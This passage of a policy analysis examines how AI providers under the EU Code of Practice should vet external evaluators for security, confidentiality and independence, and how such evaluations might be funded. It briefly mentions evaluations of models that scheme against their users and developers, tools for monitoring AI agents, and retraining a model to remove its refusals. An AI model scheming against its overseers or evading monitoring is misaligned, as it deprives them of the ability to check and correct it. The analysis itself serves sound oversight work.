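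The condition becomes a barrier when a provider asks for the same evidence for every test. If it demands both an ISO certificate and a Type 2 report for work over an ordinary interface, it shuts out most individual researchers and probably many university groups. The provider may even benefit, because it could set requirements that no evaluator meets and then rely on the Code's exemption for providers whose search for an evaluator fails. Hurel and colleagues find that the lack of standards already leads developers to restrict access out of caution, which leaves evaluators without the information they need.

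Someone reviewing a provider's rejection of an evaluator can compare it with how the provider treats its other suppliers. If its data-labelling contractors handle similar material without a certificate, it is hard to argue that the certificate is "necessary" for an evaluator. The reviewer can also consider whether the provider offered a managed laptop or a supervised room to a candidate that fell short. Even so, a provider is justified in rejecting an evaluator whose staff all share one password, at least until the evaluator fixes the problem.

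### Confidentiality agreements

The third condition covers only commercially confidential information that the evaluator needs to access, which makes it narrower than many contracts. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators generally work under individually negotiated contracts with strict confidentiality, and that the public sometimes does not learn who the evaluator was.

Providers fear commercial, security and legal harm as well as embarrassment. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) put the cost of training a leading model at tens of millions of dollars and noted growing concern about weights as a matter of national security. An evaluator that works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A published description of a weak safeguard helps attackers until the provider fixes the weakness. As an example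 of the legal risk, Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One in *Embedded Assessments*. A US court ordered the company to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A provider that invites scrutiny may likewise create documents that it has to disclose in court, which a more secretive rival would not have.

These are reasons to protect designs and unfixed weaknesses. Some agreements could go much further and treat everything the evaluation produces as the provider's confidential information. The provider would then own a finding that its model helps people spread a pathogen, and the evaluator would need permission to repeat it. That would give the provider the control that the Code's definition of independence rules out.

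A Signatory attaches external evaluators' reports to its Model Report only as far as "existing confidentiality" obligations allow, so it could write a broad confidentiality obligation into an evaluator's contract and later cite it to leave out the report. The Signatory would still have to give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and only national security law permits redactions in the AI Office's copy. But the AI Office would get the results in the Signatory's words rather than the evaluator's. The Act also binds the AI Office to confidentiality, so a clause that stops the evaluator from speaking to the AI Office does little to protect trade secrets.

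A sound agreement defines the protected information, sets an end date, and says how the evaluator will store and destroy it. The provider may check a draft report for secrets and factual errors within a fixed time. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. They also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication. If a developer withdraws from an Appendix 3.5 evaluation, the AI Office should still receive any existing results.

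The agreement should also preserve whistleblowers' rights, as Tlaie and Farrell advise. The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors as well as employees, and no contract can waive that protection. But it covers only reports of legal breaches, and a worrying test result is not necessarily a breach. It is therefore safer for the agreement to expressly exempt communication with the AI Office.

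### The hypothetical evaluator's security

The hypothetical evaluator has no certificates. Its staff use encrypted, managed laptops with two-factor login. Last year two hired testers attacked its network for a week, found one serious flaw and later confirmed the fix.

In the first setting, the team uses an interface to question the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The provider asks for an ISO certificate, which is more than this setting needs. The evaluator will hold logins to this version and a collection of its dangerous answers, so the provider issues named accounts that expire on the last day of testing, and the evaluator stores the answers in an encrypted folder that only the team can open. The weak point is the subcontracted aerosol scientist, who had planned to read the answers on a personal laptop. The evaluator meets the second condition by lending the scientist a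 managed laptop. The provider also agrees in writing not to log the new questions.

The draft confidentiality agreement covers "results and conclusions". The evaluator has those words removed, adds an exemption for the AI Office, and signs, which satisfies the third condition.

In the second setting, the team also wants to retrain a copy of the model to see how easily an attacker could remove its refusals, which requires access to the weights. If the evaluator stored the weights on its own servers, it would fail the second condition. The Code's definition of an outside attacker includes a budget of EUR 1 million, which is a sixth of the evaluator's yearly income. A week-long penetration test is no evidence that the evaluator could resist such an attack, and an ISO certificate would not be either.

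The team can instead do the retraining on the provider's premises, using the provider's machines. All three of its engineers undergo background checks, including the two who used to work for the provider. The evaluator then meets the condition in this setting too. However, its questions and scoring rules would sit on the provider's machine, so the team brings only its published 2024 test. That test is too easy for leading models, but it is sufficient here because the retraining experiment only needs to measure whether a model that has lost its refusals answers the questions it used to decline.

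## Testing whether an evaluator is independent

Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the provider, its subsidiaries or its associates for money, operations or management. The evaluator must also be otherwise free from the provider's control, "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies".

The Code defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a requirement covers, so the contract and the policy are compulsory even for an evaluator that has never dealt with the provider. A provider that accepts a university laboratory on reputation alone has checked only part of the definition. For a researcher who works alone, a page of declared interests and a few contract clauses should be enough.

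### Ties and dependence

A tie is any link between the evaluator and the provider, such as a fee for a single lecture. An evaluator depends on the provider if losing a tie would seriously harm the evaluator. The definition rules out dependence but not every tie. If it ruled out every tie, evaluators would lose their independence as soon as they started work, because the Code requires the provider to give them access to the model, information, time and computing power.

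One way to tell a tie from dependence is to ask whether the evaluator could still pay its staff, run its other tests and publish if the provider cut off all contact tomorrow. A comment from Redwood Research under the post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* describes losing official relationships with AI developers as "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Redwood has worked inside OpenAI's offices, so it has a tie, but if the comment is right, it is not dependent. A checker should confirm such a statement against the evaluator's financial accounts.

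The glossary sets no maximum share of income or number of former employees, and no minimum period since those employees left. A fixed limit would be easy to check, but an evaluator just below it might be no more independent than one just above. Without a limit, two providers can reach opposite conclusions about the same evaluator, and each has a commercial reason to be lenient with an evaluator it likes. One of the Code's recitals requires the Code to be interpreted in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which favours caution. In a doubtful case, the checker should therefore consider whether the evaluator's tie to the provider could plausibly change the outcome of the test.

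### Evidence for each part of the definition

An evaluator's accounts are the place to look for financial dependence on the provider. Two or three years of accounts, with a list of funders, will show fees, loans, gifts in kind and any shares the provider holds in the evaluator.

Operational dependence is easier to overlook. To check for it, the evaluator can list everything it gets from the provider, such as cloud servers, software, desks, seconded staff and models that grade its tests. It then notes what would replace each item and how long the switch would take. The evaluator is dependent on the provider if any essential item has no replacement.

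To test for management dependence, the checker should find out who can give the evaluator orders. The articles of association show who appoints and dismisses the directors. The checker should also find out who approves reports and whether an executive of the provider sits on the evaluator's board.

Subsidiaries are easy to identify. If Microsoft is the provider, a contract with GitHub or LinkedIn counts. "Associates" is vaguer. In EU accounting law, an associated company is one over which another company has significant influence, which the law presumes from 20% of the votes. In that sense, a provider's associates are companies it has invested in, and the definition leaves out the provider's parent company and investors. Leaving out the parent would defeat the purpose, since a parent can instruct its subsidiary. It is harder to decide which investors should count. Amazon has put billions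 into Anthropic, and many evaluators rent Amazon's servers. Microsoft and Google, the other two large cloud companies, also own stakes in AI developers, so a rule against renting from any investor would exclude nearly everyone. It seems enough to count an investor only when the evaluator could not easily stop doing business with it.

The contract should show that the evaluator is free from the provider's control. It should let the evaluator choose its methods and write its own conclusions, keep payment from varying with the results, and prevent the provider from ending the work because it dislikes an early finding. SecureBio publishes terms of this kind. It accepts money to cover the cost of some assessments and none for others, and discloses which. It refuses funding that depends on results.

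To test whether an evaluator follows its conflict of interest policy, the checker can ask for current declarations of interest and an example of the policy changing who did a test. If an organisation made up largely of former industry staff has never asked anyone to stand aside, it probably isn't following its policy.

No contract fully removes an evaluator's incentive to please the provider, because the provider can honour every clause and still not hire it again. A checker should therefore count it in an evaluator's favour if it has published unwelcome findings before.

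### Two other tests of independence

The Commission applies a stricter test to experts who carry out evaluations on its behalf. Under Article 68(2) of the AI Act, they must have expertise in AI, be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Articles 3 and 4 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out how the Commission assesses independence and selects the experts.

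Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, subtitled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum issued it on 4 December 2025, according to *Governance*, a page by Transluce, the evaluation organisation that founded and chairs the Forum. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends the standard's rule on shares. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is more critical and lists the ties that the standard misses.

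| | The Code | The Commission's own experts | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of whom | The provider tested, its subsidiaries and associates | Any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models | The company tested; evaluators disclose ownership by its competitors |
| Money and contracts | No financial dependence | Contracts with any provider over at least the past 12 months count | People stand aside if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in the company |
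| People and management | No operational or management dependence | Shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources count | A check on employment, too narrow according to Bak-Coleman |
| Disclosure | A suitable conflict of interest policy | A declaration of interest from each expert | Funding and other potential conflicts, as SecureBio applies it |
| Information security | A separate condition in Appendix 3.5 | The Commission assesses the expert's protocols before appointment | Protection of sensitive information |
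| Selection | The provider chooses | Open call, with an optional standing list; direct appointment from the scientific panel; or procurement | A checklist for evaluations, not a selection procedure |

The Commission only has to take these factors "into account", so it could still appoint an expert who had a contract with a provider six months ago. It must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before, presumably because experts can come to rely on it for work too. Experts must remain independent for the whole appointment, and the Commission may end the appointment if a change of circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence. The provider of the evaluated model may object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that ground only if the objection is "manifestly and unequivocally" proven.

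The Code has no look-back period. Its definition is in the present tense, so an engineer who left the provider a few days ago, with no shares and no plan to return, does not depend on it. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, argued that even the Commission's 12-month period was short compared with practice elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. The European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare five years of interests, and both agencies publish the declarations. Uuk also noted that research funding, access to computing and seats on advisory boards can create obligations without a formal contract. The Commission has since added declarations of interest, which Uuk had found missing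 from the draft.

A provider may use the Commission's test as a precaution. An evaluator that passes it on every factor will almost certainly have no dependence that the Code forbids, though it still needs the contract and the policy.

### Staff who hold the provider's shares

Suppose an engineer on the evaluation team owns EUR 300,000 of the provider's shares, and a bad result would delay the model's release and lower the share price by 5%. Reporting that result honestly would cost the engineer EUR 15,000. A colleague with EUR 50,000 in an index fund that has 4% of its money in the provider would lose EUR 100 from the same fall. AEF-1's rule applies to direct equity, which seems the right scope.

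A team member who holds shares in the AI company being evaluated should sell them or take no part in the evaluation. This rule penalises some people for an old job, because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares and former employees of unlisted companies often cannot sell when they like. One shareholder in a team of six would also find it hard to falsify a result unnoticed. But the team loses only one person if the shareholder withdraws, whereas if the shareholder stays, anyone who dislikes the report can use the shares to dismiss all of it.

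This follows from the definition's wording on policies, because one employee's shares in the provider do not make the whole organisation dependent on it. A policy that let that employee score the test would not be "suitable". Shares may by themselves make an evaluator financially dependent if the evaluator is an individual, or a non-profit whose endowment consists largely of the provider's shares.

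### Former employees of the provider

People who have worked for the provider know how its models behave and where its tests tend to be weak, but they may also have friends there or be reluctant to find fault with systems they helped build. AVERI, the auditing institute that tested a Google model in the enclave trial, is led by Miles Brundage. He previously led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams, as *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes. Under the Code, that history does not affect AVERI's independence from Google, but it would be relevant if AVERI tested an OpenAI model.

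An evaluator's independence from a provider they once worked for depends on more than the time since they left. A person who designed the safeguards under test should not judge them, however long ago that was. A checker should also ask whether the evaluator is still bound by an agreement not to criticise the provider, since such a ban is a form of control over their conclusions. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements that had barred them from criticising the company.

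Future jobs may be a stronger temptation than past ones, because the provider can still withdraw an offer. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who is offered four times their salary, plus equity, halfway through a test. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 would miss this offer, as well as a recent job or past consulting. A provider can partly address this by requiring evaluators to declare such ties at the start and again before anyone signs the report, and by promising not to recruit from the team in the meantime. Uuk wanted the Commission's experts to wait 12 months before joining any provider of general-purpose models or forming other ties with one.

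### Funders who have invested in the provider

Some funders of AI safety research also own stakes in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is a major donor to the field. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum as deeply entangled with industry and with charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on the dangers of AI. Bak-Coleman adds that, under AEF-1, donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

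A donor with a stake in the Signatory loses money if the evaluator's report delays a release, and can stop funding the evaluator. But the donor is neither the Signatory nor, on a normal reading, its associate. Many such donors give because they think AI is dangerous, and may welcome a critical report. If evaluators refused their money, some would have to rely on fees from the companies they test, which would hardly make them more independent.

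A funder's investment should not automatically disqualify an evaluator. It becomes a problem if the funder supplies much of the evaluator's budget, can withdraw the money at short notice and has a say in the work. A funder has much less leverage if it gives a multi-year grant and has no right to see reports before publication. The evaluator should ask its large funders about their stakes and pass the answers on to whoever checks its independence, so that they can take those interests into account.

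### Free credits and the provider's model as a grader

The Code requires the provider to supply an adequate computing budget for the evaluation, so computing credits for that purpose are not a sign of dependence. Credits that the evaluator may spend on its other research are a gift. If half its projects would stop without them, the evaluator depends on the provider even though no money has changed hands. The simplest remedy is to restrict the credits to the evaluation and have them expire when it ends.

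Evaluators also use AI models to grade answers and read records, since there are often too many for people to read. When METR and Redwood investigated the incident at OpenAI, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. If the grader comes from the provider whose model is being tested, it may share that model's blind spots or favour answers in its own style. The provider could also change or withdraw the grader during the evaluation.

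The argument for still letting an evaluator use the provider's model as a grader is that it may be the best one available, and a worse grader would make the results less accurate. This is acceptable if the evaluator could switch to another grader. The evaluator should fix the grader's version, have people grade a sample, and have another company's model grade part of the test to see whether the scores differ. Because the grading may run through an ordinary customer account, the evaluator should also have the provider confirm that its promise not to store or analyse test data covers the grading.

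### Selling consulting or training data to the provider

A firm that already advises the provider knows its systems and can start work sooner than a new firm. But losing the advisory contract could cost it far more than it earns from the test. It may also review its own work, for example by testing a safeguard it helped design. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advisory or remediation services to the companies they evaluate, by analogy with the rules for financial auditors.

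Supplying training data also creates a technical problem. If a firm sold the provider ten thousand biology questions last year and its specialists wrote the test in the same style, a high score may partly reflect the data it sold. An evaluator should not test a capability for which it supplied training data, or a safeguard on which it advised. For unrelated services, the size of the contract matters. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out any "other significant commercial business" for evaluators who work inside a company.

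Large consultancies will often face this difficulty. In September 2026, Anthropic partnered with Accenture on a new evaluation practice. Before such a practice could test Anthropic's models under Appendix 3.5, whoever checks its independence would need to know what the practice would have left if Anthropic withdrew. If it tested another provider's models, the partnership would link it to that provider's rival.

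### Evaluators owned by a rival

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that sells training data and model evaluations, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale could hardly count as independent of Meta after that. It is less clear whether Scale could test another company's model, because the Code requires independence from the provider being tested, not from its competitors.

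Under the definition, Meta's stake in Scale would not disqualify Scale from evaluating another provider's model, such as Mistral's. But a rival's affiliate may have a reason to be unfairly harsh, and the provider's secrets might reach the rival. One could defend the definition on the ground that such an affiliate has no reason to be lenient, but it might have one if two companies each owned an evaluator and expected favours in return. If Scale also sold data to the provider, the checker would have to assess that tie separately.

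The Commission has to exclude such interests itself, since it picks the expert and the provider cannot refuse. A provider choosing its own evaluator is unlikely to show an unreleased model to a competitor's affiliate, which may be why the Code has no rule against this. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 for not expressly barring control by a competitor, but the AI Evaluator Forum later wrote in a letter that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators at all. A provider would do well to apply that rule to any competitor whose stake in the evaluator brings control or access to information. A small shareholding that brings neither is acceptable if the evaluator discloses it.

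### Government institutes with cooperation agreements

The American and British institutes have tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Taxpayers fund the institutes and ministers or officials supervise them, so they don't depend on a provider for funding or management. But they need access to the models, which a company could refuse to renew, and an institute whose main work is testing unreleased models might soften a finding to keep that access.

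The agreement seems too weak a tie to count as dependence, because the institute would survive without it and could still test models on the market. The checker should read its terms. An agreement that let the company veto publication or choose which tests the institute runs would fail the requirement of freedom from control. Secondments and job moves between the institute and the company need the same declarations as in any other case.

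A government may also want the company to succeed, for example because it hopes for data centres or uses the company's products in public services. The definition does not cover this because it concerns control by the Signatory, not by a state. A provider could reduce the concern by adding a second evaluator from another country.

### What strict exclusion would cost

Rejecting anyone who has ever worked for, taken money from or owned shares in an AI company would exclude many qualified evaluators, though it would spare a provider most of these judgements. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff and contractors of the leading companies. Charnock and colleagues, in *Embedded Assessments*, think a blanket exclusion of people with prior connections would be impractical and undesirable. The remaining evaluators might be independent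 but unable to elicit a model's full capability, and a low score from an incompetent test is more dangerous than no score because people may believe it.

The usual compromise combines disclosure, recusal (standing aside from a particular test) and cooling-off periods. Charnock and colleagues add rotation, so that the same people don't assess the same company every time. Each measure has drawbacks. For example, rotation brings in new staff who need time to learn a company's systems, and cooling-off periods make it harder to recruit people who may later want a job in industry.

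Uuk would phase the rules in. Until 2 August 2028, the Commission's evaluators would face no restrictions based on past ties to providers, so they could come straight from one. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude them. A conflict from the two years before that would count only if it involved the provider under evaluation, and even then it would not necessarily exclude them. The transition would help the field grow, but it would also let people evaluate a model built by a team they had just left.

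Stricter rules for lead evaluators than for the rest of the team would limit bias without losing the expertise of people who have worked for the provider. The lead decides what to test, when to stop and what the report concludes, so a biased lead does the most damage. A provider could require that leads have not worked or consulted for it in the past three years. Other team members could join 12 months after such work ends, or earlier if someone without ties to the provider reviews their work. People who left more recently could still explain how the provider's tools work. Nobody on the team should hold shares in the provider or be negotiating for a job there. These periods are suggestions based on the practice of other EU bodies, and a provider that chooses shorter ones should record why.

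Disclosure is the weakest of these measures if no one acts on it, because readers of a report can rarely tell how much a declared interest changed a score. It works best when someone has the authority to remove a person from the team over a declared interest.

### Beliefs, friendships and reputations

Money is only one source of bias. Evaluators and company staff often share friends, training and views about which risks are serious. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on the risk of an ideological "monoculture", in which nobody questions shared assumptions. A researcher who has publicly predicted that models will soon help terrorists build weapons, or has called the idea absurd, has a reputation to protect. The inventor of a test may want it to reveal something important.

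The Code's definition covers these conflicts only in part. A friendship with the provider's head of safety could give the provider influence over the conclusions, so a suitable policy should require people to declare close friends as well as relatives. The definition does not cover hostility to AI companies, because someone who dislikes the provider is not under its control. The Code's requirement for scientific rigour protects better against hostility. Its examples include blinding, where graders do not know which model wrote an answer.

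Kalkar and colleagues allow evaluators to have opinions but want them to state their value judgements openly, leave their factual claims open to challenge and keep a record connecting each finding to the evidence. A team can also write down before the test which result would count as worrying. Using two evaluators with different outlooks is a further check, provided they report where they disagree.

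Political and ideological conflicts are harder to detect than shareholdings, and Kalkar and colleagues leave how to detect them for further research. In the meantime, a provider could reject its critics by wrongly claiming that they have such a conflict. Past criticism alone is a weak reason to exclude an evaluator, much weaker than a statement by the evaluator that no result could change their mind.

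### The hypothetical evaluator's two former employees

Two of the hypothetical evaluator's engineers used to work for the provider. One left three years ago and holds EUR 200,000 of the provider's shares, which its rules prevent anyone from selling this year. The other left eight months ago, has no shares and worked on programming tools. Neither is barred from criticising the provider, and neither is discussing a new job there.

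These two people do not make the evaluator dependent on the provider. The evaluator has 23 other staff, its own directors and its own offices, and the provider has no say in whom it employs. The problem is the evaluator's conflict of interest policy, a single sentence under which staff should "avoid conflicts where possible". The evaluator replaces it with a written procedure for declaring conflicts, names a director who can remove people from a test, and adds a contract term that payment does not depend on the results.

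Under the new policy, the engineer with shares takes no part in the test. Colleagues may use the elicitation code that this engineer wrote earlier, after checking it themselves. The engineer who left eight months ago may build and run the tests but may not lead the work, score answers or sign the report. If a tester gives up on elicitation early, the score will be reassuringly low, and it is hard to tell whether the tester made an honest effort. The team therefore sets the computing budgets in advance, and the statistician, who has no ties to the provider, decides when the scores have stopped rising.

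That leaves no experienced person to lead, so the evaluator hires a tester from a university to lead for the 20 business days of the evaluation. The tester and the aerosol scientist fill in the same declarations as everyone else. The tester also needs a background check before joining the retraining work on the provider's premises. The engineer who holds shares no longer takes part in that work.

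With these changes, the two former employees do not prevent the evaluator from being treated as independent, but the 20% of its income that comes from the provider still might.

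## Deciding who pays the evaluator

The Code has no rule on whether a provider may pay its external evaluators, or how much. It does require the provider to support their work. Appendices 3.4 and 3.5, written by Samwald and colleagues, require that external evaluators get an adequate computing budget and engineering support, for example to find bugs and refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is. Once the model is on the market, Measure 3.5 adds "adequate free access", so the provider can't charge evaluators for using it. The Code also requires "adequate staffing", which is the closest it comes to a rule on wages.

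### Whether an ordinary fee creates dependence

The only limit on payment is the glossary's exclusion of financial dependence. A strict reader could argue that an evaluator waiting for EUR 300,000 from a provider is financially dependent on that provider, at least until it is paid.

The drafters very probably did not mean to ban fees. They wrote "free" in Measure 3.5 to settle a question of money, and they could have written "unpaid" in Appendix 3.5. They also refer to providers that "engage" evaluators and require "contractual safeguards", which suggests payment, although a contract need not involve it. A ban would leave the tests to organisations funded by donors or a government, and a provider that found none of these available could rely on the exemption for failed searches. The better reading is that the definition allows a fee if the evaluator could afford to lose it and the amount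 does not depend on the findings.

A bonus for a reassuring result is unacceptable because it gives the provider influence over the conclusions. Some less obvious terms have the same effect. If 40% of a EUR 300,000 fee falls due only when the provider "accepts" the report, EUR 120,000 depends on the provider's approval. Payment per flaw found creates the opposite incentive, to exaggerate. Kalkar and colleagues would rule out both kinds of incentive and pay at milestones, such as the end of data collection, delivery of the evidence and submission of the final report.

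A fee fixed in advance removes the reward for a particular result but gives the evaluator a reason to stop early. An evaluator that ends its elicitation after 12 days instead of 20 saves the cost of eight days' work, and the client will not object to the low score that follows. The contract should therefore set a minimum number of working days and a computing budget, with a daily rate for extra work if scores are still rising at the end.

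### How evaluators were funded in 2026

Leading evaluators have made opposite choices about whether to take money from providers. METR takes none and is funded by donations from foundations, pooled funds, individuals and the UK AISI, plus a small contract to advise the AI Office on loss of control. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, or gifts made at their direction. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, took a less strict position in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, which allowed such gifts if none came from senior decision-makers and they made up less than half of METR's funding. Despite refusing company money, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

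METR accepts "significant free tokens" from AI companies and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In their study of who controls evaluators' resources, Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but a provider's credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. A checker can value such credits at list price and count them as income from the provider. If the hypothetical evaluator received EUR 0.5 million of free tokens on top of its EUR 1.2 million in fees, the provider's share of its income would rise from 20% to 26%.

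Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their users and developers, generally asks clients to pay fair market value for its work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that a working evaluation industry has to pay its evaluators. Apollo refuses pay that depends on an evaluation's outcome, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

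Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, because it doubted that a non-profit could meet the demand for its work. It raised a first round of investment, kept some philanthropic support, and set up a separate team to sell tools that monitor AI agents. It created board seats for directors who are independent of the funders and are allowed to put its mission first. The companies it evaluates could well buy the monitoring tools, so anyone checking its independence should count those sales together with the evaluation fees.

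FAR.AI combines the two approaches. According to its *We are committed to transparency*, it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, so that its donors do not subsidise them. It caps its combined revenue from these developers at 10% of its yearly total and promises to disclose the actual share. Unlike a limit on each client, a cap on the whole industry also guards against a wish to please AI companies in general.

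Governments fund their own evaluation institutes and also buy work from outside evaluators, as the Commission did from METR and from the group that FAR.AI leads.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, published FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The leading models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%, and a revised version of Epoch's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time. OpenAI had commissioned the problems and could see most of them and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

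Epoch said in January 2025 that it had made a mistake by not negotiating harder over its agreement with OpenAI, which had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and no evidence has emerged that it did, but outsiders had no way to check. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, the model scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. The difference could be innocent, because OpenAI may have used more computing power and an earlier version of the model, and the two tests used different sets of problems.

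Epoch later disclosed that OpenAI owned 300 of the problems, and arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 of them from OpenAI for a cleaner test. The benchmark also gained a funder that does not build models. Epoch AI's *Funders*, which lists donations of at least $70,000, includes a $70,000 grant for FrontierMath in March 2025 from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. A list of donations may leave out commissioned work, so a checker should ask about both donations and commissions.

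FrontierMath was a benchmark rather than an evaluation under Appendix 3.5, but the same contract terms could compromise such an evaluation. Secrecy about the funding and the funder's access to the solutions did more damage than the payment itself. An evaluator's contract should let it disclose from the first day who is paying and how much, and should bar the provider from seeing the answers to the evaluator's private questions.

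### Limits on one client's share of income

Auditing rules offer two reference points for limiting how much of an evaluator's income comes from one provider. EU Regulation 537/2014 covers the auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. If one such client supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees in each of three consecutive years, the firm must inform the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards, which may include a review by another auditor. If the share stays above 15%, the committee decides whether the firm may continue for up to two more years. Britain's ethical standard for auditors is stricter and bars a firm from auditing a listed client if it expects that client's fees to regularly exceed 10% of its fee income.

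The hypothetical evaluator gets EUR 1.2 million of its EUR 6 million income, or 20%, from one provider. To keep that fee and fall below 15%, it would need an income above EUR 8 million (1.2 / 0.15), a third more than it has. To fall below 10%, it would need more than EUR 12 million. It could instead accept a lower fee. If its other income stayed at EUR 4.8 million, the fee would have to be below about EUR 0.85 million to fall under 15%, or below about EUR 0.53 million to fall under 10%.

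These figures use total income, whereas the auditing rules compare one client's fees with all the firm's fees. Under the auditing measure, the provider supplies EUR 1.2 million of the evaluator's EUR 1.8 million in fees, or 67%. Total income seems the fairer measure for an evaluator with grants, since the grants would keep it going if the fees stopped. But a grant restricted to an unrelated project can't replace a lost fee. If EUR 3 million of the evaluator's grants were restricted in this way, the provider would account for 40% of the remaining EUR 3 million in income.

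An evaluator that has no grants and relies on equal fees from its clients needs at least seven clients to keep each one's share of its income below 15%, and at least eleven to keep it below 10%. The chairs of the safety chapter assumed that there would be 5 to 15 systemic-risk providers. If ten providers each hired one evaluator for biological risk, only one evaluator could have seven clients, and if there were only six providers, none could.

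A strict 15% rule would therefore favour evaluators with grants, government contracts or customers outside this small group. It might also leave one or two large firms testing nearly every leading model. Those firms would then hold most of the providers' secrets, and any mistake in their methods would affect most evaluations. The percentage is more useful as a trigger for questions about reserves, other income and the length of the relationship. An evaluator that earns 20% of its income from one client but has two years of reserves is less vulnerable to losing that client than one that earns 12% and is overdrawn.

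### The case for making providers pay

Providers create the risk and profit from the product, so fairness is one reason to have them pay for testing it. In environmental law, this is known as the polluter-pays principle. Kalkar and colleagues add the economic argument that companies know more about the risks of their own products than outsiders do, yet may spend too little on understanding them. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies in the US have paid fees towards the government's review of their drugs.

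When providers pay, funding also grows with the number of models that need evaluation, whereas a foundation's budget does not grow because four companies launch models in one month. A provider can sign a contract within days, while a grant application may take longer than the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most evaluations. Fees also let evaluators compete for engineers whom AI companies would otherwise hire. If an evaluator works for free, its donors are in effect covering one of the provider's business costs.

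The main objection is to companies paying their evaluators directly. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

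Most of the alternatives break that link at some cost in speed, and several still make providers pay.

| Payment model | Who bears the cost | Who decides on the money | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fee, negotiated for each test | Provider | Provider | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| Fee fixed in advance, whatever the result | Provider | Provider, before the test | The evaluator saves money by stopping early |
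| Pooled industry fund | Contributing providers | The fund's managers | Leniency towards the industry as a whole |
| Levy run by a regulator | All providers covered by the law | The regulator, within limits set by legislators | Reluctance to fund tests that could expose the regulator's own mistakes |
| Insurance | Insurer, then the provider through premiums | Insurer | Little interest in losses above the policy limit |
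| Public budget | Taxpayers | Government | Political interest in the company's success; budget cuts |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors | Attention to the risks that donors care about |

### Pooled funds

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for each company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial money, and an independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to address the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool resources.

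Capital spending is an awkward basis for the contribution because a developer that rents its computing may own few data centres and still train an equally dangerous model. The formula would have to count rented computing as well.

A voluntary fund also lasts only as long as its members want it to. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, but the board still relies on the company for further money. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make contributions compulsory and keep both AI companies and evaluators out of the fund's management. They would also set aside a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto.

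How much a fund helps depends on who selects the evaluator. If the provider still chose the evaluator and the fund only forwarded the money, the evaluator would have almost as much reason to please the provider as before. The best-known field experiment, with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, changed both how auditors were paid and how they were selected.

### What a levy might cost

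A compulsory levy is a pooled fund that providers are legally required to pay into, so none could leave. The Code is voluntary and can't impose a levy, so EU legislators would have to.

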